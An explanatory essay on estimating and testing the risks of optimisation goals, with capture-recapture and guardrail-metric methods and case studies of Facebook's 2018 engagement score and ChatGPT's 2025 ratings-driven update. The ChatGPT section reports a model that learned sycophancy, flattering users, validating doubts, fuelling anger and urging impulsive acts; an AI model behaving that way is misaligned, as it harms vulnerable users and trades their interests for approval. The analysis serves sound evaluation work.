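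The result also depends on which risks the note-taker merges. The simple formula gives a total of 45 if a stricter colleague accepts only six of the nine matches, and 22.5 if a more lenient one accepts 12. With the same people and the same answers, the estimated number of missing risks therefore ranges from 1.5 to 18. Somebody should do the matching before anyone calculates the estimate, and ideally a second person should repeat the matching.

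The most serious weakness is the assumption that every risk is equally easy to find. Suppose a goal really has 50 risks, of which 20 are obvious and 30 are obscure. Each team has an 80 per cent chance of finding any obvious risk and a 10 per cent chance of finding any obscure one. On average:

| | Obvious risks | Obscure risks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really there | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Found by each team | 16 | 3 | 19 |
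| Found by both teams | 12.8 | 0.3 | 13.1 |
| Found by at least one team | 19.2 | 5.7 | 24.9 |

The estimate is 19 × 19 / 13.1, or about 28. The teams would conclude that they had missed about three risks when they had missed 25. Their lists overlap heavily because both teams found addiction and clickbait, and the greater the overlap, the fewer missed risks the formula estimates. Webster and Kemp warn that the method fails worst when one group of items is much harder to find than the rest.

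In Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009), *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, two hospital teams each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The simple formula gives an estimated total of about 147, of which the teams had found 83. Neither list included omitted doses, the most common problem in the hospitals' incident reports. The estimate correctly suggests that the teams missed many failures, but it cannot show that the most common one was among them.

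The estimate can also be too high. If one team consists of engineers and the other of parents, their lists may overlap very little, which raises the estimate. It is therefore better to split each kind of participant between the two teams.

Software engineers have tested the method more thoroughly. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, credits Eick and colleagues with introducing it to software inspection. Eick's team applied it to 13 review sessions but did not know the true number of defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used documents with 15 to 29 known defects and combined individual inspectors' results into imaginary teams of two to six.

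The estimates tended to be too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Even one of the better versions, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others, was typically 27 per cent too low with three inspectors. But *Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models*, a study of defects that had arisen naturally, found that the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, so a company can't correct the error by always raising the estimate by a fixed percentage.

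Briand and colleagues also mention a method that takes less effort. In an earlier study, inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, and the median error was zero. They caution that relying only on guesses makes the decision less transparent. A red team could record both estimates, and a large difference would be a good reason to run another session.

### How many people are enough

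A related formula predicts how the list grows as more people take part. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted it to 11 studies in which users tried a product or specialists inspected it:

found = N(1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ)

If there are N problems in total and each person has a chance λ of finding a typical one, each person misses a share 1 − λ of them. When n people work independently, the share that all of them miss is (1 − λ)ⁿ. The average λ was 0.31, but it ranged from 0.12 to 0.58.

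| People | Share found if λ = 0.12 | If λ = 0.31 | If λ = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 31% | 58% |
| 3 | 32% | 67% | 93% |
| 5 | 47% | 84% | 99% |
| 10 | 72% | 98% | over 99% |

The middle column suggests that five people are nearly enough, while the column to its left suggests that even ten are too few. A red team doesn't know in advance which column applies to it, but it can estimate λ from its own results with Nielsen and Landauer's shortcut, which divides the number of risks two searches find together by the average number each finds, then subtracts the result from 2. The two teams in the earlier example found 24 risks together and 16.5 each on average, so λ is 2 − 24/16.5, or about 0.55, and N is 16.5/0.55, or about 30. Capture-recapture gave almost the same answer, but the agreement isn't independent support, because both calculations use the same overlap and make much the same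 assumptions.

There are good reasons to doubt that the curve applies to goals. In a usability test, an observer watches a person try to book a ticket and sees where they get stuck, but people discussing a goal in a meeting can't watch it fail. Nielsen and Landauer mention that specialists found it much harder to notice missing features on paper mock-ups than on working prototypes, and a goal exists only on paper. An interface also has a limited number of screens, while the consequences of a goal spread to families, advertisers and elections, so it isn't clear what N would count.

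The curve also overestimates how many risks teams will find when some are harder to find than others. In the earlier example with 20 obvious and 30 obscure risks, the average chance of finding one is 0.38, so the curve predicts that five teams would find 91 per cent of them. They would actually find nearly all the obvious ones but only about 12 of the obscure ones, or 65 per cent overall. In Nielsen and Landauer's own data, 15 users of an office system ran into 145 problems. More than half of those problems (76) affected only one user, which suggests that more users would have revealed more problems.

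A company can still use the general shape of the curve to decide when to stop. If the fifth person adds eight new risks, it should invite a sixth. If the fifth only rewords risks already on the list, the company should probably look for a different kind of person before concluding that the list is complete.

### Grading the list after launch

Only later events can show whether a predicted risk was real, so the team needs to turn each important risk into a statement that will be clearly true or false by a certain date, and give it a probability before launch. "People may lose sleep" doesn't qualify, because some people will always lose sleep.

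A common way to grade such predictions is the Brier score. It takes the difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares it. Lower scores are better. These predictions are for the video app's first year:

| Prediction | Probability | Happened? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-18s watch at least 10% more after midnight than similar users without the change | 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 |
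| The typical how-to video becomes at least a quarter longer | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| An audit finds that nobody is watching for more than 10% of minutes | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
| Someone filmed without permission takes the company to court | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |

The average penalty is about 0.13, which is better than the 0.25 the team would have got by giving every prediction a probability of 0.5. But four predictions are too few to distinguish skill from luck. After several launches, the company could also check whether about 70 per cent of the events that teams gave a probability of 0.7 happened. A lower percentage would suggest that its teams exaggerate, as the hospital teams seem to have done.

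The Brier score covers only the predictions a team made, so a team could score very well while missing the worst problem of the year. To work out coverage, the company therefore also needs a record of the serious problems that occurred, including those nobody predicted. Forecasts of rare disasters are also hard to grade. If a disaster doesn't happen, a team that gave it a 1 per cent chance and a team that gave it 5 per cent both get almost no penalty, though the second team thought it five times as likely.

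Acting on a warning can also make it hard to tell whether the warning was right. If the company stops counting minutes after midnight because of the list, and teenagers then sleep as well as before, the prediction that they would lose sleep will look like a false alarm. Each prediction should therefore start with "if we launch the goal as described", and if the company changes the relevant part of the goal, it should leave the prediction ungraded.

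### The trouble with famous failures

Testing a method on a goal whose failure is already known, such as YouTube's pursuit of watch time, is faster than waiting a year for results. But people may remember what happened, as with the examples in Johnson's lesson.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know about it, makes the test misleading even if the participants have never heard of the case. The facilitator knows the outcome and may spend longer on remarks that point towards it. A judge who also knows it may accept "quality could suffer" as a prediction of padded videos, although the phrase would fit many other outcomes. A language model's training data probably includes the case, so the model's success would be weak evidence of how well it would do with a new goal.

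Testing only goals that failed also hides false alarms, because a group that predicted disaster for every goal would get full marks. A fairer test would mix goals that failed with goals that did no noticeable harm, and use cases that the participants don't know. A large company could take old goals from its own records, remove the names, and give them to staff who joined later. The judges would compare each list with a written account of what happened, without knowing which method produced the list.

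Some studies have used past events more carefully. Gallop and colleagues' comparison with a real project is fair as long as nobody on the teams knew how the project had gone. Shebl and colleagues found that the hospital teams had named the types of 13 out of 22 reported incidents. All 22 happened before or around the start of the year in which the teams met, so the study did not test prediction. Some members may also have remembered incidents from their own wards, which would have made the task easier, but the teams still missed the types of nine incidents.

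### Repeating the exercise, and finding nothing

Even a fair test of one session may not predict the results of the next. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Of the 93 problems found in total, all four evaluators noticed only 20 per cent, and 46 per cent appeared on just one evaluator's list. *The evaluator effect*, a review of 11 studies, found similar disagreement among both beginners and experienced evaluators, and about both serious and cosmetic problems.

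AI red-teaming has the same weakness. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six published exercises on AI models and called the practice "ill-structured". The exercises differed in their aims, their participants and what they reported. Broad instructions were supposed to encourage variety, but some testers with limited time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Narrow instructions steer testers towards what the organisers already expect. All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model.

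Feffer and colleagues warn that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater". They would still keep it, because in each of the six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They propose questions for organisers, such as what would count as success, how much time the participants have, and whether anyone could reconstruct or repeat the exercise. A product team can answer most of these by saving the description of the goal, the exact prompts, the participants' roles and the first answers before they were merged. A second group could then repeat the exercise, and the overlap between the two lists would show how much the first depended on who took part.

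The *International AI Safety Report* adds that risks are not necessarily low just because a red team failed to find them. Bengio and colleagues cite earlier work showing that red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources. They also report that a team's make-up, its instructions and the number of rounds can strongly affect the outcome. These findings concern red-teaming of finished AI systems rather than optimisation goals.

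How much a clean result should reassure managers depends on how often the team would have caught a serious flaw. Suppose managers think there is a 40 per cent chance that a new goal has one. If the team catches such flaws half the time and finds none, the chance falls to 25 per cent (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25). If it catches only one in ten, managers learn almost nothing from a clean result, because the chance falls only to 37.5 per cent.

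A company could estimate its detection rate by planting flaws, much as Briand and colleagues used documents whose defects they knew. It would write several realistic goals for an imaginary app, hide a known problem in each, and randomly assign groups to different methods of finding it. One goal might count minutes played when nobody is in the room, and another might give advertisers a reason to prefer anxious viewers. The results would show how often each method finds flaws that the company's staff can invent. Flaws that nobody there has thought of are probably harder to find, so the real detection rate is likely lower.

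## Two goals that went wrong: Facebook's 2018 feed score and ChatGPT's 2025 user ratings

Unlike planted flaws, real failures can show what staff noticed in time and what managers did about it. Two cases are unusually well documented. In January 2018, Facebook reorganised its News Feed, the main list of posts that users see, around a measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, using a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

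Most of the evidence on Facebook comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021, while the evidence on ChatGPT comes mainly from OpenAI. Neither record describes a red-team exercise on the goal, so the cases can't show whether one would have prevented the damage.

### A metric built in a month

In 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and staff feared that people might eventually leave. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report on the documents, Hagey and Horwitz write that teams studied the decline but were never sure of its cause. The teams concluded that video and other professional content had probably crowded out posts by ordinary people.

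Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, publicly gave another reason for the change, citing research that suggested passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends. Both motives may have been sincere, but they require different measures of success. A rise in comments would show that the decline had stopped, but it would be weak evidence that anyone felt better. Axios reported at the time that Facebook would stop measuring success by time spent and use engagement, such as comments, instead.

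*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a 2021 CNN report by Metz, explains how staff chose the weights. According to an internal note from December 2017, they had "a little over one month" to decide how much a like should count compared with a comment. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also analysed experiments in which some users' posts received slightly more likes or comments than usual, and estimated how many more posts those users would go on to write. Before the launch, Facebook tested the new weights three times, at different strengths, on a subset of users.

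Many product teams collect far less evidence than this. But Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the surveys didn't seem to cover what people actually wrote in their posts and comments. The experiments were also limited, because they could show that feedback encourages people to post more, which was one of the company's aims, but not whether the resulting conversations were pleasant.

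The final weights for the first half of 2018 were:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without any text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different "tokens", or roughly five different words. Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people only belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

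The sources disagree about how many points Facebook gave event responses. Metz reports 15 points for an RSVP, while Hagey and Horwitz report five for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP. They may have seen different versions of the scale.

### What the arithmetic rewarded

Suppose one post gets 100 likes, and another gets 20 likes, four angry reactions and three long comments. If all the responses come from friends and count in full, the first post scores 100. The second scores 20 + (4 × 5) + (3 × 30) = 130, although at most 27 people responded to it. If all its responses come from strangers, its score is 130 × 0.3 = 39.

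The discount for strangers lowers the score of a quarrel on a public page relative to a friend's holiday photographs, but it doesn't help to distinguish between two public posts. If strangers had also supplied the 100 likes, the first post would score 30, still less than the second. The discount also doesn't reduce the score of a quarrel between friends.

Most of the second post's score comes from its three comments. If angry reactions had added no points, the post would still have scored 110 and beaten the first. The reported definition of a significant comment covers length but not tone, so "You should all be ashamed" would score as many points as a message of sympathy.

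Staff used these points as a success metric to judge whether changes to the feed had worked. The score that orders each person's feed is calculated separately, from predictions about what that person will do, so a post with 130 points didn't automatically appear above one with 100. But the two calculations were closely linked, because Facebook designed the ranking to encourage as much "meaningful" interaction as possible. One part of the ranking, "downstream MSI", promoted posts that were likely to attract comments or shares as they passed along a chain of reshares.

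### What Facebook foresaw

The change achieved much of what Facebook wanted. Hagey and Horwitz report that, in tests in August 2018, it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one memo, content from close connections was more trustworthy, and users found it more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

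The main side effects came to light in different ways:

| Effect | Foreseen before launch? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Less time spent on Facebook | Yes, Zuckerberg announced it | Internal tests, though one later note disagrees |
| Lost traffic for publishers | Yes, Facebook warned them | Traffic figures and complaints |
| Outrage by publishers and political parties | Partly, in an employee's question about emojis | A publisher's email, staff research and complaints from parties |
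| Misinformation and abuse in reshares | No published warning | Research by Facebook's data scientists |
| Fewer daily Android users in India | No published warning | Usage figures in April 2018 |

The first row is uncertain because the two reports conflict. Hagey and Horwitz say that time on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted. Metz cites an internal note from November 2019 that lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose. Both reports could be right if people spent more time in the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook, or if the figures cover different periods.

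Publishers lost traffic as a direct result of the design. A feed has limited space, so showing more posts from friends meant showing fewer from businesses and the media. Nieman Lab's *Facebook drastically changes News Feed to make it "good for people"* (2018) quotes the company's warning on launch day that Pages, the public profiles of organisations, "may see their reach, video watch time and referral traffic decrease". Posts that people rarely commented on would suffer most. Digiday's *As promised, Facebook traffic to news publishers declines again, post news-feed change* reported that news would shrink from 5 per cent of the feed to 4 per cent, which implied a drop of about a fifth for publishers overall.

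Individual sites differed widely from that average. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 12 per cent at ABC News and 13 per cent at BuzzFeed compared with the previous six months, but by 46 per cent at Breitbart and 53 per cent at Topix, a site known for its local forums. Nieman Lab noted that many publishers had already been losing Facebook traffic for about a year, so the change probably doesn't explain the whole decline. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that the trend also continued long afterwards.

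The problem in India was harder to predict from the formula. Three months after the launch, staff found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people there who used Facebook daily on Android phones. They concluded that recommending more videos could make up for the loss, and by the end of September they were using a mixture of MSI and video in 11 countries. Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar at the University of Massachusetts, told Metz that people use Facebook differently around the world. In Myanmar, for example, they treat it more as a news service than as a way to keep up with friends. A participant who used Facebook mainly to watch videos might have said so in a meeting.

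### How publishers and parties responded

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain about what the new feed rewarded. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed struggled to find an audience for its articles on self-care and animals. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

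Under the reported scale, a long comment from a stranger was worth nine points (30 × 0.3). If all 16,000 comments had been long ones from strangers, they would have earned 144,000 points, as many as 144,000 likes from friends. The real total was presumably lower, but an article about animals that people liked and scrolled past was unlikely to match it.

BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in changing the algorithm, but Facebook's own research supported part of its complaint. A memo from November 2018 found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. The finding was only a correlation, and people might click on such stories under any ranking system. But it showed that publishers had something to gain from annoying their readers, and the memo predicted that some would do so.

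Political parties described a similar incentive. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative, according to an April 2019 report by Facebook researchers. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that "you use what works". This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a party that has become nastier has good reason to blame Facebook, and the Polish figure was the team's own estimate.

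Outside data don't settle the question. In Spain, the proportion of insults and threats on public Facebook pages about social and political issues rose by 43 per cent over 15 months. But that period began before MSI, in the autumn of 2017, when clashes over Catalan independence would have made people angry anyway. A study of local parties in the United States, described in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, concluded that ranking changes might have doubled the shares of local Republican parties' posts relative to Democratic ones in early 2019, but the researchers said it was difficult to know the cause. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said in response to the Journal's findings that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades.

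The three tests before the launch would probably have missed this effect because a trial on only some users gives the people who supply the content little reason to adapt, as with the invented video app.

### The question about angry faces

One employee foresaw part of the problem. Facebook had offered five emoji reactions, including "love" and "angry", since February 2016. In late 2017, as the company was finishing MSI, the employee asked on an internal message board whether counting reactions five times as much as likes would fill the feed with controversial posts. News that someone had bought a coffee might get a few likes from friends, but a headline about one political figure punching another would attract angry reactions and so reach many more people.

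The question therefore came almost two years after the emojis appeared but shortly before Facebook launched the new metric, so the company could still have changed the weights before the metric affected everyone's feed.

Colleagues answered that it was possible, but that Facebook knew about the risk and was working hard not to promote "engagement bait", which usually means posts that beg for responses, such as "comment YES if you love your mother". According to an attendee's notes on a webinar about the new feed, *Facebook webinar re: January 2018 algorithm changes affecting news publishers*, the company told publishers that baiting people into commenting could get their Pages demoted. This addressed the crudest way of gaming the metric, but the employee was worried about posts that would do well even if nobody was trying to game it, such as a headline about a punch, which provokes people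 without asking them for anything.

This exchange may matter less than it seems to. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former Facebook employee who had worked on content quality said that many of the leaked posts were off-the-cuff remarks by people who took no part in the decisions. The published versions also conceal most names and job titles, so readers can't tell whether the person who asked about emojis had any influence. The warning stands out in hindsight because it was correct, and nobody has counted the warnings from the same weeks that proved wrong.

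Some of the press coverage was confusing. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised a Washington Post article whose headline began "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'". Readers could easily conclude that Facebook had deliberately rewarded anger, when "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" had the same weight as anger. Techdirt also complained that the article did not mention Facebook's later corrections until near the end. Its proposed headline said that a decision about all the emojis had "unintended consequences". This is fairer to Facebook's motives, though some of the consequences had been foreseen.

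Techdirt added that other signals counted for much more than emojis, with some replies worth up to 30 likes. The 130-point example supports this, because removing the angry reactions did not change which post won. The employee had raised a valid concern, but fixing only the emojis would have left the larger incentive in place.

### Fixes that had to protect the metric

Facebook gave the angry reaction a weight of zero in the autumn of 2020, almost three years after the employee's question. The sources differ on the earlier steps. Techdirt says that the company cut only the angry reaction, to four points, in 2018, while Metz reports that all the reactions still had equal weight in December 2019 and that anger later dropped to 1.5 points. A document from July 2020 shows staff consulting the communications department on whether zero or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable", so research alone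 did not determine the final number.

Reshares were a bigger problem. Researchers noted in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019, a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Staff later tried reducing the influence of downstream MSI on posts about civic issues and health. Early tests showed that this helped to limit the spread of falsehoods, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020.

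Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other subjects. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote to colleagues in April 2020. He was willing to test the idea, but she reported that Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

This condition meant that a repair to the metric could be rejected for lowering the metric. Downstream MSI was meant to encourage comments and shares, so removing it would probably lower MSI. If staff suspected that some of those comments and shares were harmful, a fall in MSI could be a sign that the repair was working. A fair test would have needed a measure of success that didn't count the disputed interactions.

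In an undated internal post, which Facebook's critics published among the leaked papers, a team at the company proposed removing the downstream-sharing model for all content because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. The team planned to measure the effects on misinformation and inflammatory content, but also on "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

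Questioning the ranking system may have been uncomfortable too. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" The presentation's author answered "Probably", and added that even asking "feels slightly blasphemous at Facebook". Ranking's benefits were obvious because usage fell immediately whenever staff switched it off, but its costs were more diffuse. Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users* quotes a note, apparently the same presentation, warning that ranking by engagement "runs the risk of favoring the problematic". Other employees disagreed in the comments.

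A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI had not been a "sea change", since the ranking already used likes, comments and shares, and that the company continually refined the formula. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to find these exploits and limit the damage. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

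Meta, Facebook's parent company, describes the current feed in an undated public guide. The system still combines predictions into a score for posts from friends, groups and Pages that a user follows, using thousands of signals and more than 100 prediction models. Some models predict whether a post is problematic and should appear lower in the feed, and another uses surveys to predict whether the user will find a post "worth your time". Users can also ask to see more or less of a kind of post.

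The guide sorts the models by how well they identify valuable posts, and Meta says it tends to use those in the top group most often. That group still includes predictions of whether a user will "meaningfully interact" with a post and how many further comments it will attract if the user comments on it or shares it. The "worth your time" prediction is in a lower group. Meta doesn't say how much weight each prediction gets, so outsiders can't work out how often a worthwhile post ranks above one that starts an argument.

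### ChatGPT learns from thumbs

In a chatbot, the goal influences what the model writes rather than which posts people see. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, during one stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt and each answer is rated using several "reward signals". Training then makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the result, as they do in a feed formula.

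The April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below its answers. This was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how giving user ratings more weight could change the model. Someone asks for an opinion on a plan to quit a job and sell homemade candles. A frank answer gets 0.8 from the main reward signal and 0.4 from user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.88 to 0.78. If they have a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 1.05 to 1.00. The flattering answer wins at any weight above 0.4, even though the main signal still scores the frank answer higher.

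OpenAI believes something like this happened. Its early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. These changes included the new ratings signal and others involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI does not mention in its account any test that removed the changes one at a time, so the user ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

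The resulting behaviour is called sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines it as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly pursue[s] human approval". The updated ChatGPT complimented users but, according to OpenAI, it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

### How good results outweighed the testers

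Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety checks, gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and had experienced staff talk to it at length. These conversations, which staff called "vibe checks", were meant to catch problems that might not show up in the measurements.

In April, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy as a risk in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it.

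Managers had to weigh encouraging numbers against a vague unease. They chose to launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test results were less independent of the new training goal than they looked. The test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the training had just begun to reward thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please people would naturally do well on both, so the test and the goal shared a weakness. The same would be true on the invented video app if one trick raised both minutes and completed videos.

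OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation. In that post, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

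OpenAI took days to correct ChatGPT, while Facebook took almost three years to remove the weight its feed score gave to angry reactions. One likely reason is that flattery is easy to recognise in a single conversation, whereas a feed's effect on politics is visible only across millions of posts. OpenAI could also return to an earlier model, while Facebook would have had to persuade publishers and parties to abandon habits that were working for them.

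OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its reviews and to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or human judgement even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and to publish known limitations with smaller updates as well as major ones. The software developer Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, found OpenAI's first explanation thin but compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure. The second explanation is still a company's account of its own mistake, and a promise to listen to testers doesn't show that managers will do so when a competitor is about to release a new model.

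User ratings did contain some information about what people wanted. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. By OpenAI's figures, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune estimated at about 100,000 people. Their attachment doesn't prove that the model was good for them, but it makes what users like harder to separate from what benefits them than a list of risks might suggest. A team that wants to use ratings as a goal has to decide in advance whether it is trying to increase how much users like the product or how much they benefit from it.

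### Unnamed risks and overruled ones

The published documents contain no warning about Android users in India. Nobody in the meeting seems to have known about the risk, so more courage to speak up wouldn't have helped. When nobody names a risk, a team can look for people with different experience or ask a different question.

The proposal on reshares failed for a different reason. The one person who could approve it was unwilling to accept a material loss of engagement. Staff had already identified the problem, tested a remedy and presented it to him, so a longer list of risks would have made no difference. It might have helped to agree, before anyone knew the results, how much engagement Facebook would give up for a given reduction in false or abusive posts.

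The question about angry faces lies between the two. The employee named the risk and explained how the formula would cause it, but the published exchange contains only a reassuring reply and no sign that anyone measured the effect before launch. The company could have used one of its three tests to compare the share of controversial posts under different emoji weights. That comparison would not have shown how publishers would adapt, but it could have answered the employee's question.

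OpenAI's testers had the opposite difficulty. They could observe the model's behaviour but didn't describe it precisely enough to outweigh the A/B results. The company already had a name for the risk of flattery, and the new reward signal was a reason to test for it. If someone had asked before training what kinds of answer earn an undeserved thumbs-up, flattery would have been an obvious reply. Testers could then have given the model bad business plans and counted how often it praised them, so that managers had a number to weigh against the favourable ratings.

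## Turning listed risks into tests before launch

A team can easily overrule a vague unease like that of OpenAI's testers. Choosing a measurement and a limit for a risk before anyone sees results makes it harder to dismiss. The plan below does this for lost sleep, one of the risks listed for the hypothetical video app.

| Step | Entry for lost sleep |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | The score counts a minute at 2 a.m. in full, so long videos that autoplay keep people up |
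| Measurement | The share of evening sessions in which the viewer is still touching the screen after 1 a.m., now 1.00% |
| Limit | A rise of 0.02 percentage points, to 1.02% |
| Design | An A/B test in term time, then a group kept on the old goal for six months |
| Stop rule | No launch unless the A/B test rules out a rise as large as the limit |

The measurement counts touches because playing rain sounds on a phone while someone sleeps does no harm. It also needs to be checked before launch for ways it could be gamed, since a redesign that required fewer taps would lower the figure even if nobody went to bed earlier.

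The limit is a judgement about what the company will accept. If viewers start 50 million evening sessions a day, a rise of 0.02 percentage points means 10,000 more late nights daily. An experiment can't determine whether that is tolerable, but people will judge it more honestly before they know how many extra minutes the new goal adds.

### A goal with limits

Lost sleep then becomes a guardrail metric, a second measurement that must not worsen beyond a set limit while the team pursues the main goal. With several guardrails, the full goal is:

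maximise E[value] subject to E[harmₖ] ≤ limitₖ for every harm k

E[ ] is the expected average across users. The value might be minutes watched, and the harms might be late nights, complaints and minutes played with no one watching.

Setting a limit differs from giving each harm a negative weight in the score. Suppose a new version adds three minutes per user per day and raises late sessions to 1.05 per cent. If the team had subtracted half a minute for each additional 0.01 points of late sessions, the penalty would be 2.5 minutes and the new version would still score higher than the old one. Under the limit, the new version fails no matter how many minutes it adds.

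Companies often compare each version with the one before it. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a system that automates research on industrial recommenders and accepts a change only if no protected metric worsens by more than a fixed allowance. Such a rule lets small losses add up. If every launch may add 0.02 percentage points to the share of late sessions, 25 launches can raise that share from 1.00 to 1.50 per cent without breaking the rule. The team therefore also needs a fixed ceiling.

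Microsoft's experimentation team recommends computing guardrail metrics in every experiment on a product, whichever feature it tests. For the video app, that would catch a new notification sound that keeps people awake, even if nobody had expected the sound to affect sleep.

### What counts as passing

Treating "no significant rise" as a pass is a common mistake. A small test will hardly ever find a significant rise, so the easiest way to pass would be to test on very few people. Spotify's experimentation service, Confidence, instead uses a non-inferiority test, which a metric passes only if the data show that it has not worsened by more than a set margin. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), the paper behind Confidence's method, adds a second test for whether the metric has worsened at all, and explains that running both guards against margins that are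 wider than necessary.

Four possible results for the video app show how the two tests work together:

| Plausible range for the change in late sessions (points) | Below the 0.02 limit? | Clearly worse? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.010 to +0.018 | Yes | No | Pass |
| +0.004 to +0.016 | Yes | Yes | Pass, but reconsider the limit |
| −0.030 to +0.050 | Not shown | No | Test more people |
| +0.025 to +0.045 | No | Yes | Stop |

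Airbnb has used a similar set of rules, according to InfoQ (2021). One flags a launch if a metric falls by more than a threshold, another requires the test to run long enough to give a reasonably precise answer, and a third flags any statistically significant fall, however small. The third is meant for especially sensitive metrics, such as revenue. A red team could ask for that rule to cover measures of children's sleep too.

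Spotify warns that each additional guardrail requires a larger sample. If a harmless change has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of ten unrelated guardrails, it will pass all ten only 11 per cent of the time. Teams that lose good ideas this way will soon want to drop the guardrails.

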